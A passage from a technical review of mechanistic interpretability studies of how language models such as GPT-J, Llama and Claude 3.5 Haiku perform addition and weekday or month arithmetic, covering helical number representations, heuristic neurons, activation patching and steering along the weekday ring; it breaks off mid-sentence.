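| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 25 | Sum of the angles | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | 42 |

All four positions match both 42 and 142, because every period divides 100, so the model has to use the line or something else to distinguish sums above 99 from those 100 lower. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of GPT-J's neurons affect the scores of possible answers in a wave with a period of about 200, and suggest that this could help the model tell such sums apart.

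They divide the calculation in GPT-J into four steps:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices to the last token. (An attention layer in GPT-J consists of 16 heads, each of which can bring in different information.)
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for $a + b$, with some help from attention.
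4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, together with a few heads, convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The evidence for these steps comes from activation patching at the last token. At some layers, a nine-term helix for $a + b$ restored the right answer better than 27 principal components. The researchers then separated each component's direct effect on the scores from its indirect effect through later layers. Across MLPs 14 to 18, the output matched the helix for the sum more and more closely, but its effect was mostly indirect. From MLP 19 onwards, the match worsened and the direct effect grew, as one would expect if these layers were turning a finished sum into an answer.

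Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads were enough to reproduce 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect. Eleven carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ and attend to those two tokens. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, take the helix for the sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, carry all three helices, so only they might help to compute the sum. The MLPs matter more than the heads, and 11 of the 28 account for 95 per cent of the MLPs' combined effect.

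The researchers also examined about 1 per cent of the model's neurons, 4,587 in total. With the rest held at their average values, the model still solved 80 per cent of the problems it had solved before. A neuron's input, before the nonlinear function is applied, often rose and fell with $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. They fitted it with the formula

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \Bigl( c_t\, t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t}) \Bigr), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

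The fit uses 27 parameters to describe a neuron's input on 10,000 problems. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. Neurons in MLPs 14 to 18 depended mainly on the terms for $a$ and $b$, and neurons in later layers on the terms for $a + b$.

### The missing multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do not know how MLPs 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum. They suspect that the model uses the addition formulas for cosines and sines, but could not isolate this calculation. They cite the Pizza algorithm as evidence that a network can do such a step in many ways.

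This gap matters because rotation distinguishes the Clock algorithm from other methods. A model that represents all numbers as helices may well represent a sum as a helix too, whether it obtained the sum by rotation, by averaging or from a stored table. The experiments show that GPT-J has helices before and after the addition and which layers lie between them, but they give much weaker evidence about the operation itself. Nanda and colleagues found the products of cosines and sines in their small network, with the expected weights, but there is no comparable measurement here for GPT-J.

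The evidence is also weaker in the other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for $a + b$ affected the answer less than in GPT-J and Pythia, although Llama is by far the most accurate of the three. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its MLPs, unlike those in the other two models, multiply two signals together.

Of GPT-J's wrong numbers, 45.7 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent exactly 10 too high. These errors are better explained by the model's final scores than by failed carries. The strongest wave in the scores usually had a period of 10, so it also raised the scores of the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. The scores also tended to decline as the numbers grew, which favoured the lower of the two. If failed carries were the cause, answers that were 10 too low should have occurred mostly when the last digits added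 up to 10 or more, but they were not significantly more common in those problems. This suggests that GPT-J often has a good representation of the sum and goes wrong when it converts it into an answer.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion. They argue that language models add, subtract, multiply and divide using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, none of which is sufficient on its own. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B but report similar results for Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts contained only a problem such as "226 − 68 =".

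Attention again plays a small part. Three heads in Llama 3 8B copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last token, and three more heads are enough for most operations. A linear probe could not read the answer from the last token before layer 16, and from that layer on the important components are MLPs. In each of these layers, about 1.5 per cent of the neurons (200) were enough to produce the answer.

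Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons was active. In subtraction problems, one neuron responded when the result was between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded when an input or the result left a certain remainder, when its digits matched a pattern (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place), or when the two inputs were equal. The researchers classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way.

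The classification is fairly lenient. A neuron counts as following a rule if the rule applies to at least 60 per cent of the problems that activate the neuron most, and there are many possible ranges, remainders and patterns to choose from. Switching neurons off provides stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and reduced it less on other problems. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. This happened at every stage of training that the researchers examined, so the heuristics do not seem to replace an earlier method.

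The neurons do not follow their rules perfectly. For example, a neuron that is active for most even numbers may be inactive for 226. Problems that Llama answered wrongly had more applicable neurons than usual on average, but together these neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less. Nikankin and colleagues contrast this with a true algorithm, which would work for every input. They accept that Fourier features are involved but regard them as only part of the mechanism, and they note that Zhou and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on addition.

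### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on the internal workings of its models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is larger and more recent than GPT-J. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable network. Each feature of this network is active in a limited set of situations, and researchers can trace how the features affect one another to produce an answer.

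For $36 + 59$, the researchers found two parallel paths. One uses approximate values, such as "about 36" and "about 60", to get a sum of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's last digit, 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A rough linear representation of numbers and a circular one with period 10 can be combined in the same way.

The last-digit path contains features that work like entries in an addition table. One of them is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it raises the scores of answers ending in 5. In a text where the model would have predicted the year 1995, the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9. The prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18. The model also uses such features for intermediate results. In $(4 + 5) \times 3$, the features for $4 + 5$ would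 normally lead it to answer 9, but the context shows there is another step, and the model answers 27.

*Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the method, reports that the features for addition differ in precision. Some specify the last digit, others an exact range, and others only an approximate range. These categories resemble the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in single neurons, though the two groups studied different models and used different units of analysis.

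### Four descriptions of one calculation

All four accounts separate the approximate size of the answer from its last digit.

| Account | Model | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | Slow waves | Fast waves |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Line and circle of period 100 | Circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Neurons for ranges | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns |
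| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Path with approximate values | Path with last digits |

The same neuron can be described both by a wave and by a rule. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos\frac{2\pi}{10}(a + b - 8)$ and the neuron becomes active when the input exceeds 0.85. The input is 1 if the sum ends in 8 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron by a wave of period 10, and Nikankin and colleagues by the rule "the result ends in 8". Similarly, a neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 could be responding to the peak of a wave with a long period. Both groups studied GPT-J and found that a small share of its neurons is responsible for addition, so they may largely be describing the same neurons.

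The same ambiguity affects the table of last digits in Claude. Anthropic's replacement network might split a circle into separate features for 6 + 9 and 9 + 9, as sparse autoencoders do with the weekday ring, even if the original model computed all sums of last digits in one uniform way. But the features could reflect a real table, since there are only 100 pairs of digits to learn. The successful replacement of 1995 by 1998 fits both possibilities.

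The accounts disagree about what attention does. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the main source of the answer's last digit, whereas in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, the heads mostly move information and the MLPs compute. Part of this conflict may come from how attention's role was measured. In GPT-J, some late heads pass on a sum that earlier MLPs have already computed, so their output would contain waves that peak at the right answer even though the heads did not do the addition. Removing fast waves from all attention layers could also damage the copies of $a$ and $b$ before they reach the MLPs. The models themselves may also work differently, since only GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned.

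The deeper disagreement is over whether the calculation counts as an algorithm. If a model had neurons for each possible last digit of the sum, and they responded in the same way to every pair of inputs whose sum ended in that digit, together they would perform addition modulo 10, even if they were described as many separate rules. The gaps that Nikankin and colleagues found in the neurons' responses are evidence against this regularity, as are neurons that respond only when the two inputs are equal. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted has no term for $a - b$, so it cannot represent these neurons well, and it leaves about a quarter of the performance unexplained. But a collection of unrelated rules would not explain why a helix for the sum, with just nine terms, restores so many answers in GPT-J.

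These models most plausibly add with a regular structure of waves that their neurons implement imperfectly and supplement with special cases. It is unknown whether the regular part is strictly a rotation. One could test this by measuring the output of MLPs 14 to 18 for all pairs of inputs and checking whether the products of cosines and sines have equal weights, as they did in the network trained modulo 113. Under the Pizza algorithm, the signal would instead be weaker for pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on a circle.

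## Calendar arithmetic: whether the model turns the circle

A language model could work out which day comes four days after Friday in at least two ways. It could turn the weekday circle, which would be the Clock algorithm with seven positions. Friday lies at 205.7 degrees, and four steps add another 205.7, giving 411.4 degrees, the same direction as Tuesday at 51.4 degrees. Or it could use ordinary addition, along with a way to convert between day names and numbers. It would treat Friday as 5, add 4 to get 9, and convert 9 into the second day of the week, Tuesday.

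A model that adds first can have an intermediate result of 9 that is distinct from 2. A model that only turns the weekday circle cannot, because 2 and 9 are the same point on it. A circle also has no beginning, so turning it from Sunday to Monday should be no harder than turning it from Tuesday to Wednesday. A model that adds first needs an extra step when the sum is above 7, which should make those cases harder.

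### The calendar questions

Engels and colleagues wrote two sets of prompts. The 49 weekday prompts have the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and cover every combination of a starting day and an interval of one to seven days. The 144 month prompts combine each of the twelve months with intervals of one to twelve months. An answer counted as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the valid names.

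| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 correct answers for weekdays and 12 for months, so GPT-2 cannot do either task. It has clear circles for both, so having a circle is not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

The other two models err in different ways. Mistral's wrong answers were mostly one step too early, as if it had counted the starting day or month as the first step. This was true of 13 of its 18 wrong weekdays and 17 of its 19 wrong months. It got every question about one or two days right and every question about seven days wrong. Llama 3 8B seems to favour certain answers, since 18 of its 20 wrong weekdays were Tuesday or Thursday. It even gave Thursday as the day after Tuesday. Neither pattern shows which of the two methods the models use. Mistral's errors,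 for instance, could come from a rotation that stops too early or from a sum that is one too small.

Both models did no better than guessing on prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡", which pose the same kind of problem without the calendar.

### Setting the day's angle

To find out whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues replaced the day in the hidden state with a different one, using only its angle. They worked at the token for the input day or month, such as "Monday", one layer at a time. They first reduced the hidden states from all the prompts to five principal components to limit overfitting. They then fitted a circular probe $P$ to these components by minimising

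$$\sum_j \bigl\lVert P\,W h_j - c(\alpha_j) \bigr\rVert^2, \qquad c(\alpha) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state for prompt $j$, $W$ extracts its five components, and $\alpha_j$ is the number of the input day. For months, 12 replaces 7. To change the day to $\alpha'$, they replaced the hidden state with

$$h^* = \bar h + W^\top P^{+}\bigl(c(\alpha') - P\,W\bar h\bigr),$$

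where $\bar h$ is the average over all prompts and $P^{+}$ converts a position on the circle back into principal components. The new hidden state is thus the average state, moved within the plane of the circle until the probe reads the new day. It contains nothing else about the original prompt. The researchers averaged out the rest because the model might otherwise have recovered the original day from some other part of the vector.

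The intervention uses only the label of the new day, not a hidden state from a prompt containing that day. For a prompt about two days from Monday, setting the angle to Friday should make the model answer Sunday. Engels and colleagues ran 294 such experiments on weekdays and 1,584 on months, and measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, setting the angle worked almost as well as replacing the whole hidden state with a real one from the other prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. This comparison is slightly unfair, because only the circular intervention removed the competing information. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

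The circle that the researchers found with a sparse autoencoder also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average score difference was −2.58 with a circular probe fitted to the principal components and −2.01 with one fitted in the autoencoder's plane, where negative values mean the new answer won. The autoencoder's plane transferred better between layers. When the researchers used both layer-8 probes on layer 6, the principal-component probe had no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder probe still reached −2.32.

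They also tried positions that no real day occupies. In layer 5 of Mistral, they swept the radius from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and the angle through 100 values, and recorded the model's top answer at each point. They concluded from the resulting map that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

These experiments are good evidence that the later layers read the day from the circle, but they change only the input to the calculation. If a later layer used the angle to identify Friday, looked up the number 5 and added 4, setting the angle to Friday would have the same effect as in a model that rotates the angle.

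Engels and colleagues also looked for a representation of the answer. Their patching experiments suggest that attention brings the day and the interval to the last token, where MLPs compute the answer, which becomes visible around layers 20 to 25. The first two principal components there showed no circle, so they fitted a regression that predicted Mistral's layer 25 hidden states from the identities of the input day and the interval, and subtracted its predictions. The remainder formed a clean circle in the order of the answers. They took this to suggest that the model may use either the Clock algorithm or the Pizza algorithm, which averages the inputs. However, the circle is weak evidence for either, because weekday names form a circle regardless of how the model calculated the answer.

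### Where Llama 3.1 8B combines the inputs

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B performs the calculation itself. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with intervals of up to two full cycles. They also asked about the 24-hour clock and ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

Their scores are not comparable with those of Engels and colleagues because the models, wording and scoring all differ. For intervals of up to one cycle, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 82 per cent of the month questions correctly, whereas Llama 3 8B had scored 59 and 99 per cent, reversing the order of difficulty. The wording alone can change accuracy a great deal. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the month of a birthday some months away, its accuracy was 51 per cent, and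 when they asked when a pregnant woman would give birth, it was 19 per cent.

To find where the model combines the two inputs, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace that carries one particular piece of information. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and a second prompt asks for six months after October. If a subspace carries the input month and nothing else, copying that part of the hidden state from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer December, two months after October. With $h_o$ for the original state and $h_c$ for the other one, the patched state is

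$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o).$$

The columns of $R$ are the directions of the subspace, with eight for months and weekdays and up to 16 for the other tasks. Training adjusts these directions until the model gives the expected answers, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers repeated the search in every layer for the interval and for the answer. The next table gives the percentage of unseen prompt pairs for which the swap had the expected result at the last token of the prompt.

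| What the subspace carries | Position in layer 18 | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input (month, day, hour or number) | Before the MLP | 93.4 | 98.7 | 94.0 | 61.7 |
| Interval or second number | Before the MLP | 97.5 | 98.5 | 95.6 | 63.8 |
| Answer | After the MLP | 85.2 | 98.3 | 94.3 | 96.6 |

In the calendar tasks, the model represents the two inputs separately just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after the MLP, swapping the input month succeeds about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the whole answer becomes possible. Addition follows the same pattern, except that its two inputs are harder to separate. The researchers trained each search on only one task, so the training did not force the results to agree on layer 18.

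Patching whole hidden states shows that the interval reaches the last token by layer 15. When the researchers patched that token's state from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", the model answered Saturday, which is two days after Thursday. Swaps of this kind succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The day stays at its own token until about layer 17, and then an attention head seems to copy it to the last token.

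If the model rotated a weekday circle to get the answer, that circle should be present at the last token when the inputs meet there. Feucht and colleagues fitted circular probes using the same method as Engels and colleagues. They found a circle of input days at the input token across the layers, but could not reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had formed.

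This missing circle is not conclusive, because the probes could use only the first five principal components. In Mistral, the circle of answers did not show in the leading components and appeared only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the two inputs. Similar effects could hide a circle in layer 18 of Llama. The case against rotation therefore depends more on what the hidden states in layer 18 do contain.

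### From August to 14 and from 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the intermediate result is a number by swapping it between month problems and ordinary sums. They combined the answer subspaces for months and for addition, then copied the part of the hidden state in the combined subspace from one kind of prompt to the other. The searches that found the two subspaces had not been trained for such swaps.

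Patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, the sum of 6 and August's number, 8. Across all the month prompts, the patched model gave the expected sum in more than 60 per cent of cases. The intervention never raised the probability of a month's name. Prompts whose answer was the same month also led to different numbers. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, but the patched model answered 3 for one and 15 for the other.

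The exchange also worked in reverse. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into any month prompt made the model answer February. With months and weekdays, the model did not just repeat the number 14. At layer 18, such patches gave the expected name or hour at least 40 per cent of the time in all three calendar tasks, and for months they did about as well as the model does on ordinary questions.

The 60 per cent figure includes cases in which the model answered 114 instead of 14. Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 would produce this error, since each has the same value at 14 and 114. The researchers suggest that calendar questions never require the hundreds digit, because the sums are small.

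Patching from weekday prompts into addition produced numbers that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. On this numbering, the intermediate sum for four days after Friday is 13 instead of 9. The researchers had to assume the same shift when they patched in the other direction. They suspect the shift occurs because weekdays, unlike months, have no fixed numbering (many calendars begin with Sunday). They describe this part of their results as messy and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days.

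### Steering with waves from ordinary addition

If the sum in layer 18 is an ordinary number, it should consist of the waves that models use for numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained circular probes with every period up to 150 to read the sum from the last token of addition prompts. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out, and longer waves were strong but less sharply separated. They then applied the same probes to the calendar prompts without further training and also saw circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

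They used these probes to change the sum. The question "What is four months after March?" has the sum 7, so the model should answer July. To make it 6, one turns the state on each circle to the angle for 6, which is $\theta = 2\pi \cdot 6/T$ for period $T$. In a formula, with $\hat s$ and $\hat c$ for the sine and cosine that the probes read before the change,

$$\tilde h = h + (g\,r\sin\theta - \hat s)\,\hat w_{\sin} + (g\,r\cos\theta - \hat c)\,\hat w_{\cos}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\hat s^2 + \hat c^2}.$$

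The vectors $\hat w$ are the directions of the two probes, $r$ is the original distance from the centre of the circle, and $g$ is the strength of the intervention. The researchers intervened on periods 2, 5 and 10 at once for weekdays, and added 20 and 50 for months and hours. Averaged over all prompts, the model shifted towards the intended answer, which is June in this example. Since the probes had been trained only on sums such as 8 + 5, the calendar tasks must share at least some of their directions with ordinary addition.

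The strength $g$ was 10, so the steered states lay ten times as far from the centre as the real ones. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that these waves alone may not fully override the later layers. For this reason, Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The averages also combine very different results. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

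The steering experiments also never tested whether the model converts a sum such as 14 to February, because the month targets ran only from 1 to 12. The evidence for that conversion comes from patching.

In the weekday experiment, the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 fix only the last digit of the sum, so they cannot distinguish 6 from 16. If Monday is 5, then 6 means Tuesday and 16 means Friday. The researchers got their best steering results by numbering the days from Saturday = 0, which matches the last digits of the sums from 10 to 16 when Monday is 5. Some other part of the hidden state presumably distinguishes 6 from 16.

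### Twenty-eight neurons

Each neuron in a Llama MLP multiplies two numbers computed from the hidden state. The first is the dot product of the hidden state with the neuron's gate weights, passed through a smooth nonlinear function. The second is the dot product of the hidden state with the neuron's up weights. The result scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state.

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely within the answer subspaces. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they selected 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's MLP. They selected 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of the neurons in these three groups were among the 28. The table shows how accuracy, in per cent, changed when the researchers kept only these neurons in the layer's MLP, set them to zero, or reversed their signs.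 The calendar figures are for intervals of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 |

Removing the 28 neurons cuts addition accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing the thousands of others in the same MLP lowers it by only 8 points. Most of that smaller drop comes from sums of two large numbers, so the list of 28 probably omits some neurons for long waves. Accuracy on the calendar tasks stays well above chance without the 28, so the model must produce part of its answers some other way. The neurons still matter for these tasks, including the birthday and pregnancy questions, which the researchers had not used to identify the neurons.

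The 28 neurons fall into groups, each with one period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). The activity of a group's neurons rises and falls with the sum at that period, and their output vectors lie in the plane of the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The output vectors of the period-5 neurons, each scaled by its neuron's activity, add up to a vector that points roughly to remainder 2. In the same way, the period-10 neurons point roughly to last digit 2, and the period-2 neurons point to even. The model thus does several modular additions in parallel, none of them modulo 7, 12 or 24.

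The neurons also help to fill a gap in the evidence on ordinary addition. Rotation requires products of the two inputs, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 Llama neurons respond mainly to one input through the gate weights and to the other through the up weights, so their activity is such a product. In one of them, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up weights respond when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Both conditions hold for 15:00 plus six hours, and the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1.

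The six neurons with this period cannot form an addition table with one neuron for each pair of remainders modulo 5, because there are 25 pairs, although a single neuron could be mistaken for an entry in such a table. The neurons don't prove that the model uses the Clock algorithm either. The researchers did not compare the neurons' products with the addition formulas for sines and cosines, a comparison that Nanda and colleagues did make for their small network. Also, in ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix both inputs in both the gate weights and the up weights.

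Two of the neurons respond to parity. One is active when an even and an odd number add up to an odd one, and the other only when two even numbers add up to an even one. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction, but the second neuron's activity is always negative, so it pushes the hidden state the opposite way. Setting just these two neurons to zero moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from July to June and August. This supports Goodfire's suggestion that small circles help separate numbers that lie close together on large ones.

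### The circle identifies the day

The two groups' findings are compatible because they concern different tokens and layers. In Llama, later layers use the month circle at the token "August" to identify the month in the prompt. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, the month and the interval are in a form that the neurons for ordinary addition can use. The MLP adds them in base ten, and a circle of months appears again a few layers later, before the model outputs a month. Engels and colleagues intervened at the month token, where the angle matters under either hypothesis.

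*Spokes, not a Ring* cites the result as an example of a model representing a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the computation. That is right about the addition, which the model doesn't appear to do by rotating the circle. But the model does use the circle to identify the input, since changing the angle changes the answer.

The reconciliation requires some extrapolation because the two studies used different models. Engels and colleagues intervened in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues in Llama 3.1 8B. The two Llama models are closely related and share a tokenizer. Mistral's tokenizer splits 14 into two digits, so a mechanism that produces the whole of 14 at once might be less useful in Mistral. A rotation or an average on the weekday circle remains possible for that model.

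The model uses addition to answer questions about months, and Goodfire suggests that this saves parameters because one mechanism serves several tasks. This is plausible, since ordinary sums are common in text and the model has to be able to do them anyway. No experiment has yet tested the explanation by following how the mechanism develops during training.

### Errors after December

The mistakes of Llama 3.1 8B give some independent support to the idea that it adds first. The table shows its percentage accuracy by the size of the sum before conversion, counting January, Monday and 01:00 as 1.

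| Task | Within one cycle | In the second cycle | In the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Weekdays | 95.2 | 87.8 | 25.0 |
| Hours | 100 | 81.1 | 17.8 |

Calculating four months after November is harder for Llama than calculating four months after January. The two would be equally hard on a circle, so some part of the calculation must treat the year as having a beginning and an end. Longer intervals are also more likely to go past December, but Feucht and colleagues found errors even for two months after December.

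Patching shows that when the model answers a month question wrongly, it has often added correctly but failed to turn the sum into the right month. One question it gets wrong is "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 (10 + 20). When the researchers patched from wrongly answered month prompts into addition prompts, the correct sum still came out in 63 per cent of cases. When they inserted sums from addition prompts into month prompts, the results got worse as the sums grew, much as they do for ordinary questions.

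However, the size of the effect depends on how one asks. Of the 144 month questions with intervals of up to a year, 78 go past December. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered about two thirds of these correctly. Llama 3 8B got 77 of the 78 right when tested by Engels and colleagues, who worded the questions differently and allowed only month names as answers. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompts of Engels and colleagues, also counted only month names, and reported 95 per cent accuracy over all 144 questions. Even if every error was on a question that goes past December, the model would have answered about nine tenths of those 78 correctly. A model can therefore convert sums between 13 and 24 quite reliably under favourable conditions, but a low error rate on these questions would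 not show that it does so by rotation.

Mistral's accuracy depends more on the length of the interval than on whether the count passes Sunday. For intervals of up to four days, it made no mistakes on the ten questions that pass Sunday and two on the eighteen that don't. For intervals of five days or more, it was usually wrong in both cases. Addition followed by a faulty conversion would not produce this pattern, which is another reason not to assume that Mistral works like Llama.

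Llama 3.1 8B also fails at explicit modular arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues asked it 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", with inputs up to 200 and $k$ up to 100, and its accuracy was low for most values of $k$, including 7, 12 and 24. It still did worse than on the calendar tasks when they limited the sums to the same range. This failure makes more sense if the model adds and then converts than if it turns a general-purpose circle, which one might expect it to use here too. Every question about months needs the same conversion, from a small set of sums to twelve familiar names, and the model can learn it from text about dates. But an explicit question requires the remainder for whatever $k$ the prompt specifies, and the neurons in layer 18 only work with periods that suit base ten.

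### Other questions and other models

How the model turns 14 into February is still unknown. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse the layers that perform this conversion, although many of the model's errors arise there. The model might subtract 12, or it might have learned separately that 2, 14 and 26 all lead to February. Separate learning would help explain why accuracy drops sharply for larger sums, since text seldom mentions a twenty-sixth month, but a subtraction that grows less reliable would produce a similar drop. It is also unclear how the earlier layers convert the position of "August" on a circle of twelve months into an 8 represented by base-ten waves.

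All of these questions require counting forwards. The researchers did not test questions such as "what month is four months before July?" or questions about the interval between two months. Subtraction might use the same neurons with one angle reversed, or a different mechanism.

The closest thing to a replication in other models is by Haim and McNamee, who used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B version 0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B. These models scored 95, 85 and 70 per cent on the month prompts of Engels and colleagues. To steer a model from one month to another, Haim and McNamee averaged the hidden states for each month at the input token and added the difference between two averages, such as February's minus January's. They did the same for the interval. At the last token, they grouped the prompts by the model's answer and used the differences between the groups' averages.

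In all three models, changing the input month or the interval had its main effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at the last token had its main effect in the last third. The switch was abrupt, and the same pattern appeared with weekdays and clock times. This agrees with both earlier studies, in which the day stays at its own token until the middle layers and the answer then forms at the last token. But adding the difference between two averages would work whether the model rotates or adds, so the experiment does not test for a base-ten sum. Mistral and Qwen would be good candidates for the exchange between "6 + 8 =" and "six months after August", which can distinguish a result of 2 from a result of 14.

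## Between Monday and Tuesday: a continuous ring or seven separate states

Nobody disputes that the points for the seven weekdays form a circle, but the space between them could still have no meaning. The positions of the days themselves matter, since moving a hidden state from Monday's position to Friday's changes the model's answer to a calendar question. The continuity claim is that a point on the arc between Monday and Tuesday also represents something in between, such as Monday night or doubt about which of the two days the text refers to.

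To support the claim that the ring is continuous, researchers would need to show that some ordinary text puts hidden states on the arcs between days, and that later layers treat those states as intermediate values. This matters for steering because, if the claim is false, steering along a smooth curve through the seven days mostly passes through positions that the model does not use.

### Very early on Monday

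Engels and colleagues noted that the days in their rings sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. Their definition of an irreducible feature does not require continuity, but they thought it would make the ring more convincing as a representation of time. They therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the hidden states from layer 30 onto the first two principal components of the day names. The "very early" phrase for each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" phrase lay closer to the next day. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

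The directions match what a continuous ring would produce. But the experiment consists of plots, does not include phrases unrelated to time for comparison, and does not test whether the model uses the shift.

"Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday on Mistral's ring. This shows that the ring can have more than seven occupied positions, but not that it is continuous, because a separate word can have its own position due to the words that appear around it in text. The map of Mistral's top answers can't show whether the ring is continuous either, because the top answer has to switch abruptly somewhere even if the probabilities change gradually.

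### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found smooth changes in output when they moved hidden states around the ring in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and worked at the last token of the prompt, in layer 28 of 32. They chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. Their procedure has four steps:

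1. Reduce the hidden states to 64 principal components, group them by the correct answer, and average each group. This gives one point per day.
2. Fit a smooth closed curve, called a periodic cubic spline, that passes exactly through the seven points.
3. Fit a second curve to the model's outputs in the same way. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together.
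4. Move the hidden state along the first curve from one day to another, stopping at 50 positions, and record the output at each one, averaged over 16 prompts.

To compare two outputs $p$ and $q$, they used the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\bigl\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q \bigr\rVert .$$

The ring comes from the small probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. If it always gave its answer a probability of 1, all seven days would be at distance 1 from each other and the outputs would form no ring. If it instead gave its answer 90 per cent and each of the two neighbouring days 5 per cent, the distance would be 0.76 between neighbouring days, 0.97 between days two steps apart and 1 between days three steps apart.

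The researchers compared steering along the curve with the usual method, which moves the hidden state in a straight line. They measured the departure from the output curve as

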